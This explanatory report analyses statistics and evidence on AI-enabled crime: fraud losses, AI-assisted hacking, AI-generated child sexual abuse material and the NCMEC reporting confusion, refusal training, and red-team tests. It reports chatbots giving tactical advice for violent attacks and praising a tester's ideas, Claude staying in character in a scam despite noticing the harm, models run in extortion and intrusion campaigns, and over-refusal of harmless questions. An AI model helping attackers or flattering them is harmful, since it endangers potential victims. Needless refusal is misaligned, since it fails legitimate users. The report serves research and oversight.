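| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Average loss | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment fraud, number | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) |
| Investment fraud, average loss | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Everything else, average loss | $13,100 | $14,500 |

The average loss in an AI complaint was nearly twice the overall average, mostly because a larger share of AI complaints involved investment fraud, where victims lose large sums with or without AI. Investment fraud made up about 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Excluding investment fraud shrinks the gap between the averages to about $1,400.

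This breakdown is approximate because the crime types in the FBI's tables cover only about 60% of the AI complaints and about three-quarters of all complaints. Excluding the unclassified complaints raises the last two averages to about $16,700 and $18,200, so the gap between them stays small.

Within investment fraud, the AI complaints still involved about 22% more money. AI may have helped the scammers take more from each person. Alternatively, better-organised gangs may both use more AI and choose richer victims, in which case the AI may have added little.

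The count of AI complaints is probably too low. IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down. Someone who believed they were talking to a real person on a dating app would have no reason to mention AI. Investment complaints that mentioned AI came to $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment fraud, and the FBI takes this gap as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. The gap alone can't prove that, since some of those scams may not have used AI, but the cases from Cambodia and China make the FBI's explanation plausible.

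The undercount is probably worst for intrusion, because companies rarely see which tools the attackers used. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their reported losses came to zero. The $32 million total for all ransomware also far understates the harm, because it generally leaves out lost business and repair costs, and some victims report no amount.

The label can also include crimes in which no one used AI. A fake investment in an AI company would seem to qualify even if the scammers wrote every message themselves, and a victim may blame AI for something a person did.

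Even a perfect tally of losses from scams involving AI would not show how much money people lost because of AI, since it would include each loss in full, however small AI's part in the crime. If a victim had reported a theft the size of Binance's in 2025 and mentioned the hijacked tool, that year's AI-related losses would have been about eight times as large, even if the tool mattered as little as Segal says. Measuring uplift requires knowing how much money criminals would not have taken without AI, which a complaint form cannot record.

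The yearly totals don't isolate AI's contribution either. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. They then took three years to double again. AI may have contributed to the later growth, but losses were growing faster before chatbots became widely available. IC3 first used the AI label in 2025, so nobody can yet use it to measure a trend.

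### How much AI adds to theft

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that criminals were mostly fitting AI into methods they already used. In September 2026 Anthropic described a much larger change, writing that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. It argued that lone criminals can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

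These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the companies used different standards. OpenAI looked for new tactics and for abilities that users could not have got from public sources. Anthropic looked at how many people an operation needed and how much they had to know. The extortion campaign against 17 organisations would add little by OpenAI's standard, because criminals already knew how to carry out each stage, but it was a large change by Anthropic's, because one person did the work of a team. Anthropic's standard is more useful for theft, because losses depend more on how many victims one thief can reach than on whether the method is new.

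OpenAI based its view on more than 40 networks, including propaganda campaigns, that it had disrupted since February 2024. The 2025 report describes three groups of hackers in detail. They asked ChatGPT for help with pieces of code, translation and fixing errors, and it refused plainly malicious requests. OpenAI found no sign that they gained new abilities. But the hackers used the code elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see the results, so it might have missed a large increase in how quickly they worked or how many victims they reached.

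Anthropic could see more, because in many of its cases Claude was operating inside the victims' systems. These cases are strong evidence of speed and scale, but weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. Anthropic calls several of the opportunistic hackers in these cases "advanced", so their success mainly shows that capable criminals can do more. Anthropic also listed only the most notable cases, which would leave out beginners who tried to use Claude for a break-in and failed.

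The best evidence about unskilled people comes from Anthropic's 2025 report. It describes North Korean workers who fraudulently obtained remote programming jobs at technology companies to earn money for the government's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. Anthropic also found people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. Anthropic judged these users' skill by what they asked for. An expert in a hurry may also make simple requests, but someone who needs help with every routine work message is probably not an expert.

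The disagreement is partly due to timing. Models improved in the eleven months between the two reports, and AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the hacking operations Anthropic reported in 2026. But Anthropic had already written in August 2025, two months before OpenAI's report, that a single operator with AI could have the impact of an entire criminal team. At that time, the two companies were looking at different uses of AI. The hackers in OpenAI's report asked a chatbot for parts of a program, while the extortionist Anthropic described had a tool that could run the program and act on the results.

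The companies still largely agree about scams in 2026. Anthropic says the dating apps stood out for their scale and used no new technique for misusing a model. OpenAI did not find AI-written content decisive by itself. A scammer still has to reach people, win their trust and get the money out, and AI has so far mainly made the conversations with victims cheaper.

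## How AI is used to make child sexual abuse material, and what the figures show

Offenders use AI to make sexual images of invented children, to sexualise photographs of real children, and to make new images of people whose abuse was recorded years ago. Much of what the public knows about the scale comes from two organisations that receive reports and examine the material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, and NCMEC runs the CyberTipline in the United States. Newspapers and politicians have quoted figures from both, and for half a year many of them badly misread one of NCMEC's figures.

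### How offenders make the material

The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that a general image model learns what children look like and what sexual activity looks like, and can combine the two unless the developer prevents it. The first fully synthetic abuse videos that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, were jerky and unconvincing. By the end of 2025, the analysts were seeing realistic films with several characters and changes of location, some with synthetic children's voices.

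Other offenders start from a photograph of a real child. In 2024 a British court convicted Hugh Nelson, who had used software with an AI function to turn everyday pictures of children into abuse images. He sold some and gave others away. Members of offender forums have discussed making such images of children they know.

Some offenders fine-tune a model for this purpose, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The fine-tuned model can repeatedly reproduce one child's likeness. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models on a single dark web forum. Some imitated identified victims of abuse, and others imitated child actors, influencers and young sports stars. Members mostly share these models for free and earn admiration from other members. One member had received more than 3,000 thanks.

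"Nudify" services need no such skill. They turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and some now also produce sexual videos. Their operators market them for use on adults, but many of the known users are children. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of those police arrested were teenagers. About one in eight British 13- to 17-year-olds say they have seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others, according to a UK Safer Internet Centre survey cited by the IWF.

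In June 2025 the IWF received its first reports of AI-made CSAM on chatbot services, where users could act out abuse with a simulated child and generate pictures alongside the chat. People can now come across this material without searching the dark web. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, members of the public found some of these sites through adverts on mainstream social media.

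### Who is harmed

For a child whose face is in the picture, it may make little difference that the body is synthetic. A girl whose classmates made fake nudes of her when she was 14 said the images brought "the same shame and the same guilt" as a real photograph would have. People who see such a picture may not know it is fake, and the child cannot easily prove it. The Children's Commissioner for England has found girls posting less online to protect themselves, and compares this to not walking home alone at night.

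Fake images also mean that blackmailers no longer need a real intimate picture to threaten a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a picture and the offender made one instead. NCMEC counts more than 275 directly identified victims of AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them.

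British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software, so these figures are not a count of AI images.

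AI causes a different harm to people whose past abuse was photographed. The IWF describes a woman it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whom a trusted person abused between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have trained models on the old photographs and offered the models for free. These models can keep adding scenes that never took place to what was once a fixed set of images. Another survivor, whom the IWF calls Megan, fears that altered images could make it look as though she had enjoyed the abuse.

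In a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% said they constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse, and 30% said this had happened. The survey predates these AI tools, so it doesn't measure their effect, but it shows why new pictures with a recognisable face would matter to a survivor even if no new abuse took place.

Some people have suggested that AI-generated images showing no identifiable child could give offenders a safe substitute for real ones. The IWF says that no evidence supports this, and that viewing the material reinforces sexual interest in children. It cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children of people who used CSAM on the dark web. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said viewing it had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought contact afterwards.

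These answers are alarming, but they don't settle the question, because the respondents were answering about CSAM generally and people who already wanted contact with children may have been more likely to seek out the images. Testing the substitution theory would require following similar people with and without access to synthetic material, which no researcher could ethically arrange. The theory also assumes that the images involve no real child, but offenders often train the models on photographs of real abuse.

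AI-generated images make it harder for investigators to find and protect real children. When police receive a picture of a child they don't recognise, they have to work out whether that child exists and is in danger now. They may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist instead of helping one who does, or wrongly dismiss a photograph as synthetic and leave a child with the abuser. Offenders have discussed using AI to alter real abuse footage so that nobody can identify the people in it. Some may also claim in court that a genuine recording is AI-made, although the Internet Watch Foundation says such arguments are limited at present.

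### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Its total for 2024 and 2025 is 15,036, which leaves 7,007 for 2024. In January 2026 the IWF announced a 260-fold rise in such videos. In March, its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gave the rise in images and videos together as 14%. Both figures are accurate, because the first covers only videos.

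| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +14.6% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |

Videos went from almost nothing to 43% of the total, while still images fell by a third, which offset most of the rise in videos. Several video models that anyone could download came out in 2025, and IWF analysts think that people who had been making stills switched to video. The IWF does not record who makes what, so this is the analysts' impression, though it fits the numbers well.

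The 260-fold rise is so large partly because analysts found only 13 videos in 2024. If they had found 100, the same 2025 total would have been a 34-fold rise. The change is still real, because realistic synthetic video barely existed at the start of 2024, but the multiple can't be used to predict what will happen next.

Of the 3,443 videos, 65% fell into Category A, compared with 43% of videos made without AI. Category A is the most severe of three categories in British sentencing guidelines and includes rape and sexual torture. The IWF concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent content. That is plausible, since a synthetic video can depict anything, but the two groups of videos may also come from different places. AI-made still images are less extreme than the videos. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts 23% of them in Category A and 64% in the least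 severe category. Of the still images made without AI, 15% were in Category A. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made still images.

AI-made stills were about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the foundation labels an image as AI-made only if it has evidence of this. According to Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026), that evidence can be an obvious mistake in the picture, a statement by the victim or information from the person who made it. Analysts now find few mistakes, and sometimes they know that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the event never happened. A convincing image of an unknown child, with no note about its origin, would probably be counted as a photograph. As the models improve, the count could therefore miss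 a growing share of the images they produce.

The IWF also sees only part of the internet. It takes reports from the public and, unlike most hotlines, is allowed to search for material itself, on the open web and the dark web. It cannot see images that an offender makes at home and keeps, or files that people exchange over encrypted connections. Its totals depend on where its analysts choose to look and how much they find in each place, so a few large collections can change a year's figure considerably. The 2024 total averaged 36 items per report, compared with 16 in 2025.

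The newest figures suggest that the fall in still images did not last. Analysts assessed 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 40% rise in the title compares those six months with all of 2025, for which she gives a total of 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's own annual data. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the year's total would be nearly three times that of 2025.

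Surveys of children suggest that the problem is far larger than the hotline's figures indicate. In a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year. That figure is presumably extrapolated from a sample, and some children may be wrong about how the fake was made or whether one exists. But the IWF counts only files that reach its analysts, who may never see a fake that a few classmates share on their phones.

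### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with AI-made images, and most did not concern abuse images of any kind, so that total does not measure the number of AI-made abuse images.

The misunderstanding began in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Its headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate".

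Amazon's reports came from scanning the data it collected to train its AI models, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation (published in Malaysia by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*). An automatic tool compared the files with a database of known abuse images, and Amazon removed and reported apparent matches. The company said that none of the reports concerned AI-made material, and that it had set the tool to catch too much rather than too little, which produced many false positives.

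Amazon later had people review the matches. It says 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports (0.4%) concerned real CSAM, and it has retracted the rest. Amazon had scanned billions of files, so even a very small error rate could produce this many false reports. One false match in every 2,000 files, for example, would produce a million false reports from two billion files. A loose setting made sense for cleaning training data, where wrongly removing a harmless picture matters little, but much less sense for deciding what to send to an organisation that passes reports to the police.

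Readers at first wrongly thought the reports were about AI-made images. After Bloomberg's article, they could reasonably have concluded that Amazon's training data contained more than a million real abuse images, but that figure was far too high.

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, put much of the blame on NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for an image that a model made, a user's written request, an old abuse photograph uploaded to a chatbot, or a file in training data. When Pfefferkorn, who studies the subject at Stanford, and a colleague interviewed NCMEC staff in February 2025, the staff said that companies used the box in different ways. She wanted a more detailed form and a public correction, and argued that lawmakers could not make sound policy while believing the wrong number.

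NCMEC answered that it had begun a multi-year overhaul of its reporting system, but that a better form would not help if companies left it blank. It also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before. Amazon's reports had included neither the files nor the digital codes that identify them. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her team had made clear to Amazon that the reports were useless for investigations. Amazon said at the time that it lacked the details because of how it had obtained the data. It has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material, so it was able to recover at least some of the details.

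Pfefferkorn criticised both organisations, and the evidence supports her. Amazon could have explained its reports in a few sentences. NCMEC knew that the box was ambiguous and that one company accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total, yet it published the figure without a breakdown.

It has since published one:

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
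| CSAM in training data, from companies that identified it as such | more than 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it with an uploaded file and written instructions | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no written instructions | more than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
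| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |

These add up to about 1.43 million, which leaves some tens of thousands of reports unexplained. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a narrower total of 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI CSAM. This is the sum of the three categories about users making, possessing or altering it, and about 80% of the reports are in the vaguest of the three. Someone who uploads an existing abuse photograph to an AI service has very probably committed a crime, but the service may have refused to produce anything, so even the 182,000 is not a count of AI-made images.

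Without Amazon's scans, the 2025 total is still around 400,000 reports, about six times the entire 2024 total. Some of that increase may come from companies looking harder, and a third of the 400,000 reports contain too little information to classify. Even so, Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January that there had never been a massive increase, and that reports of AI-made CSAM were very low in number, now looks too strong. She relied partly on McNulty's remark that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". McNulty was speaking to journalists who were asking about training data, and may have been referring only to that data.

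NCMEC also counts individual files, and between January 2023 and December 2025 its staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made. The companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 that way. Their labels therefore understated the number of AI-made files by a factor of 14, although the tick box had greatly exaggerated it. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files in 2025 alone. Even if all 158,000 had been among them, they would have made up only about 1%, close to the share the IWF found among still images. Both organisations have difficulty recognising realistic fakes.

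### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, when users asked for them. A study cited by the IWF and reported by the *Guardian* on 22 January estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 270,000 a day.

The estimate is not directly comparable with the IWF's or NCMEC's figures, because it covers sexualised images of people of any age, and a sexualised image of a child is not always illegal. In January, for example, IWF analysts saw an offender share 16 images on a dark web forum and say that Grok had made them, which the analysts could not verify. Three met the legal definition of CSAM in Britain, all in the least severe category. The analysts judged another eight exploitative but not criminal.

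If even one in a thousand of the 3 million images had met that definition, a rate used here only for illustration, Grok would have produced 3,000 in 11 days, about two-thirds as many AI-made stills as the IWF found in all of 2025. A popular service could therefore produce more of these images than a hotline finds, with few of them ever reaching the hotline's analysts.

Committed offenders mostly avoided Grok. On the forums that the IWF monitors, users warned one another that a company running its own service could keep records and help the police identify them, and some forums banned members who tried to make CSAM with such a service. The IWF notes that Grok requires less technical skill than many downloadable models. That makes it more likely to attract people who would never install a model themselves, such as a teenager with a classmate's photograph.

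xAI hosts Grok itself, so it could have screened the images and reported the users. But more than half of its reports to NCMEC in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. NCMEC says xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

In February 2026 the IWF, NCMEC and five other organisations called on governments to ban nudify tools. The ban they proposed would cover any AI function that removes clothing from pictures, so it would also apply to a general-purpose chatbot with that function.

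## How models are trained to refuse, and how well it works

After its first stage of training, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. It has learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question about how to hurt someone may well be an answer. Developers then train the model to refuse. This training works fairly well against blunt requests from people who give up easily, but less well against people who keep trying.

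### From a written policy to a trained habit

Developers start with a written policy on what the model should decline. OpenAI publishes its principles in a document called the Model Spec. It trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. It also wants ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence from people interested in facts, history or prevention, while leaving out operational detail.

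Next, staff collect example requests. Some are plainly harmful, some are harmless but sound alarming, and many fall in between. The model writes several answers to each request, and graders score them against the policy. People can do the grading, but training needs so many scores that developers often use another model instead.

A training program then adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to give the answers that scored well. In reinforcement learning, a common way of doing this, an answer gains or loses ground according to how its score compares with the model's average score for that request. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous question in three ways:

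| Possible answer | Chance before training | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 50% | 0 | −0.38 |
| Flat refusal | 30% | 0.6 | +0.22 |
| Safe, general answer | 20% | 1 | +0.62 |

The average score, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is 0.38. The update therefore makes the instructions less likely and the other two answers more likely, and it favours the general answer most strongly. If the graders had given the flat refusal the top score, the same arithmetic would have produced a model that mostly refuses.

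The program makes a great many tiny adjustments, which leave the model with tendencies rather than a list of forbidden requests. The model treats a new request much as it learned to treat similar examples, so it may answer a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording or refuse a harmless one in alarming wording. Many newer models also write out some reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice a problem, though they don't always act on it. In the dating-app fraud, Claude sometimes identified the harm to a user in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway.

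### Refusing, or answering in general terms

A historian, a novelist and someone planning an attack could all ask a chatbot, in exactly the same words, how the gunman in a famous massacre prepared and why nobody stopped him.

If the model has no other information, it can't treat the three people differently. A full answer helps the attacker, but a refusal fails the other two. Attackers are rare, so a model that refuses turns away many harmless people for each attacker it obstructs, and that attacker can still look for the answer in a library.

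A model can compromise by giving a safe, general answer about a shooting. It can describe the warnings that people missed, how the police responded and what changed afterwards, but leave out what the gunman carried and how he obtained it. A historian gets most of what they wanted and an attacker learns little of practical use, but a novelist may find the answer thin.

Any earlier messages can help tell the three apart. A stated reason is much weaker evidence, because the attacker can also claim to be a historian.

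OpenAI moved towards general answers for roughly this reason. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025), a paper by a team at the company, describes the change. Earlier models in effect judged the request and then either complied or refused. The newer training scores the answer, which has to be as useful as possible without breaking the safety policy. In OpenAI's own tests, models trained this way were both safer and more helpful on requests that could have innocent or harmful purposes, and the mistakes they did make were less serious.

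Unlike a flat refusal, the compromise has the weakness of keeping the conversation going. Several general answers can add up to something specific. They may also give a person dwelling on violence the feeling of power that one threat-assessment specialist described to Mother Jones.

### Why long conversations and fiction weaken refusals

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after twenty cooperative replies, another one fits the pattern better than a refusal. Each request may also go only slightly further than the last, so no single message looks like the plainly harmful examples from training. In a very long conversation, the model may give little weight to an early warning sign or no longer have access to it. Short examples are also much easier to write and grade than conversations lasting weeks, so training probably covers long conversations less thoroughly.

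OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. By April 2026 the company said it had made ChatGPT better at recognising subtle warning signs across a long conversation, but it gave no figures.

Persistent users can also get a harmful answer by repeating a request. If a model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63). At that failure rate, a model that refused 1,800 harmful requests, the number of refusals OpenAI counted in the Tumbler Ridge case, would also have answered about 18.

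Fiction is also difficult because developers want their models to help write crime novels and war films, which are full of violence. Training therefore rewards the model for writing threats, plots and killers' thoughts in a story. It also has to teach the model to notice when a detail would work just as well in real life, which is harder than recognising a violent subject. OpenAI's reviewers faced the same difficulty when they read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's role-play.

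### Tests with simulated attackers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online harm, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots and published the results in March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They ran the tests in November and December 2025, posing as users in the United States or Ireland.

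In each scenario, the simulated user first showed an interest in violence and later asked for practical help, such as where to attack or which weapons to use. The researchers recorded whether the chatbot gave that help and, separately, whether it tried to discourage the user. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, GMA Network reported. The figures for Perplexity, Meta AI and Claude come from Security Management, and the figure for ChatGPT from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*.

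| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each helped in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused more than half the time |
| Claude | Mostly refused, and discouraged the user in 76% of responses |

Harici places ChatGPT among the chatbots most willing to help, but its score was better than average. The Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that the ten chatbots together enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases. For that average to be right, the five chatbots without a figure in the table must have helped in at least roughly 80% of their responses.

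Chatbots that refuse to help plan violence do not always discourage it. Snapchat's My AI often declined to help but did not reliably try to change the user's mind, according to Particle News' *New report finds most major chatbots aided teens in planning violent attacks*. Character.AI at times encouraged violence.

These failures are harder to excuse than a wrong guess about whether a historian or an attacker is asking, because the simulated boys had already given signs of what they wanted. Many of the chatbots seem to have ignored those earlier messages when responding to the later practical question. The chatbots also often became more dangerous as a conversation went on, according to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals*.

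A Mother Jones reporter tested only ChatGPT on 14 April 2026 and published the results in May. Using a free account, the reporter spoke to ChatGPT aloud and hinted more and more strongly at a mass shooting, but never stated a plan to kill. In the first conversation, the hints triggered safety advice and ChatGPT stopped giving useful answers. In the second, which lasted about 20 minutes, it gave extensive tactical advice and praised the reporter's ideas. Towards the end it began refusing again, helped once more when the reporter gave an innocent and true reason for asking, and then kept refusing.

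The reporter never found out why the two conversations went so differently. A chatbot's wording is partly random, so two similar conversations can turn out differently, and one refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail. A threat-assessment expert who read the exchanges called the safeguards sporadic at best, though ChatGPT answered "Yes, absolutely" when the reporter asked whether its safeguards were adequate to stop someone planning an attack.

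### What the companies replied, and what the tests leave out

After the CCDH test, Meta said it had made a fix and Microsoft said Copilot now had additional safety features, Particle News reported. Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. OpenAI refused to answer Mother Jones's questions about the magazine's test, including whether OpenAI's automated review had flagged the account, but said it had "already strengthened" its safeguards.

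Google and OpenAI's point about newer models is fair, because companies replace their models every few months and many people no longer use the products tested in December 2025. But the Mother Jones test, done at least three months after CCDH's, found similar failures in ChatGPT. That test was one reporter's experience, and the article doesn't identify the model, so it can't show whether ChatGPT had become better or worse on average.

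Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* says CCDH's findings appear limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are a small sample of the ways people talk about violence, and asking several questions within each one does little to broaden it. The researchers also wrote the warning signs themselves, so real attackers may be vaguer, as the one in Tumbler Ridge sometimes was, or much more explicit.

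The scores don't measure uplift either. In one response that CCDH documented, ChatGPT provided maps of a high school campus. A chatbot shouldn't give those to a boy who has been talking about a school shooting, but he could probably have found them himself. Outside testers also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a separate screening model, and they usually can't see whether the company would have closed the account the next day.

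More fundamentally, neither test included harmless users. A chatbot that refused every question would have scored perfectly on CCDH's test. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal". That is a reasonable standard for CCDH's scenarios, but a useful comparison of products would also count how often each one refused harmless users such as the historian. Claude's good result is less informative without that count.

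In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It triggered their safeguards but got past them every time, according to its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

Two more recent tests of ChatGPT with simulated children mostly covered other dangers. The first, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

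Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes the second test, which is apparently also by CCDH. The researchers judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks. Most of the examples concern self-harm and suicide, so the 41% isn't comparable with the 61% from the earlier test and doesn't show that ChatGPT has become safer.

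The Christchurch Call Foundation grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. Its Elevate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to people who bring them a grievance, and whether the chatbots could push those people towards violence (Jankowicz, 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*). The foundation has run it on 11 chatbots. The benchmark matches the danger that worried the threat assessors more closely than a count of answers about weapons and targets does.

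### OpenAI's limits of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even when that detail is available elsewhere online. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new rules. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons and how the attacker got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

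These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. In the example of the three identical questions, OpenAI has decided that all three people should get the general answer, regardless of the historian's explanation. The Mother Jones test illustrates the case for this rule, because ChatGPT could not know that the reporter's innocent reason was true, and an attacker could have typed the same thing just as easily.

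ChatGPT will also become more cautious with potentially dangerous information when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. If someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account.

ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if their questions look harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. OpenAI's age prediction system estimates who is a teenager from signals such as how a person behaves on the service. Anyone who is judged to be under 18 or gives an age between 13 and 17 goes automatically into the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The system now keeps checking for new signals and can move people later. Adults it has misjudged can prove their age through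 an outside company, Persona.

OpenAI said the new safeguards would start reaching users within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company has not said how many adults its system wrongly treats as teenagers. The number could be large even if the system is accurate. If 900 million of ChatGPT's users were adults and the system misjudged 1% of them, nine million adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's version.

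The age rule would also have missed most of the known attackers. The Finnish boy was 16, but those in Las Vegas, Tallahassee and Tumbler Ridge were all at least 18 when they attacked. The limits that apply to users of all ages, and the response to warning signs, are more relevant to adult attackers.

### The cost to harmless users

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured it in *XSTest*, using 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third of the questions outright. It had apparently learned to react more to alarming words than to what the person wanted.

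Llama 2 is more than three years old, and OpenAI moved to general answers partly to fix this kind of failure. But a general answer can also withhold too much, and a test that counts only refusals will miss that. For example, a military historian might ask how an attack unfolded and instead get a paragraph about its effect on the community.

Under the October limits, OpenAI knowingly gives worse answers to some people with legitimate questions. Historians, journalists and teachers have good reasons to study how attacks happened, and people who work in violence prevention need to know more than most. A 17-year-old who hunts with their family may have an ordinary question about looking after a rifle.

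The usual defence of these limits is that legitimate users can find the details elsewhere. If so, attackers can too, and the limits only delay both groups slightly. The limits make most sense for help that goes beyond looking things up, such as reconstructing an attack from scattered reports or comparing several attacks to see which did the most harm. A historian loses the same help, but usually has the training and patience to do without it. The rule on reconstructions and comparisons is therefore easier to defend than the rule on teenagers' harmless questions, which mostly withholds ordinary facts.

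Ending a chat is a harder choice. It stops a chatbot from encouraging someone for hours, but the chatbot then can't ask an ambivalent young person what is wrong, which the expert Mother Jones consulted recommended doing. The person may also move to another service, as OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge attacker planned to do.

OpenAI has not defined the warning signs that would lead ChatGPT to end a chat, and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably. It plans to publish its first report on its safeguards in early 2027, with data from the second half of 2026. To judge the new limits, outsiders would need to know how many chats ChatGPT ended and how many of the users affected were found on review to have posed no danger.

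## How classifiers screen requests and answers

With refusal training, the same model judges harm and writes the answers, so a long conversation or a fictional setting that draws it into answering can also weaken its judgement. Developers therefore often run a classifier alongside the main model, and the service acts if the classifier's score passes a threshold.

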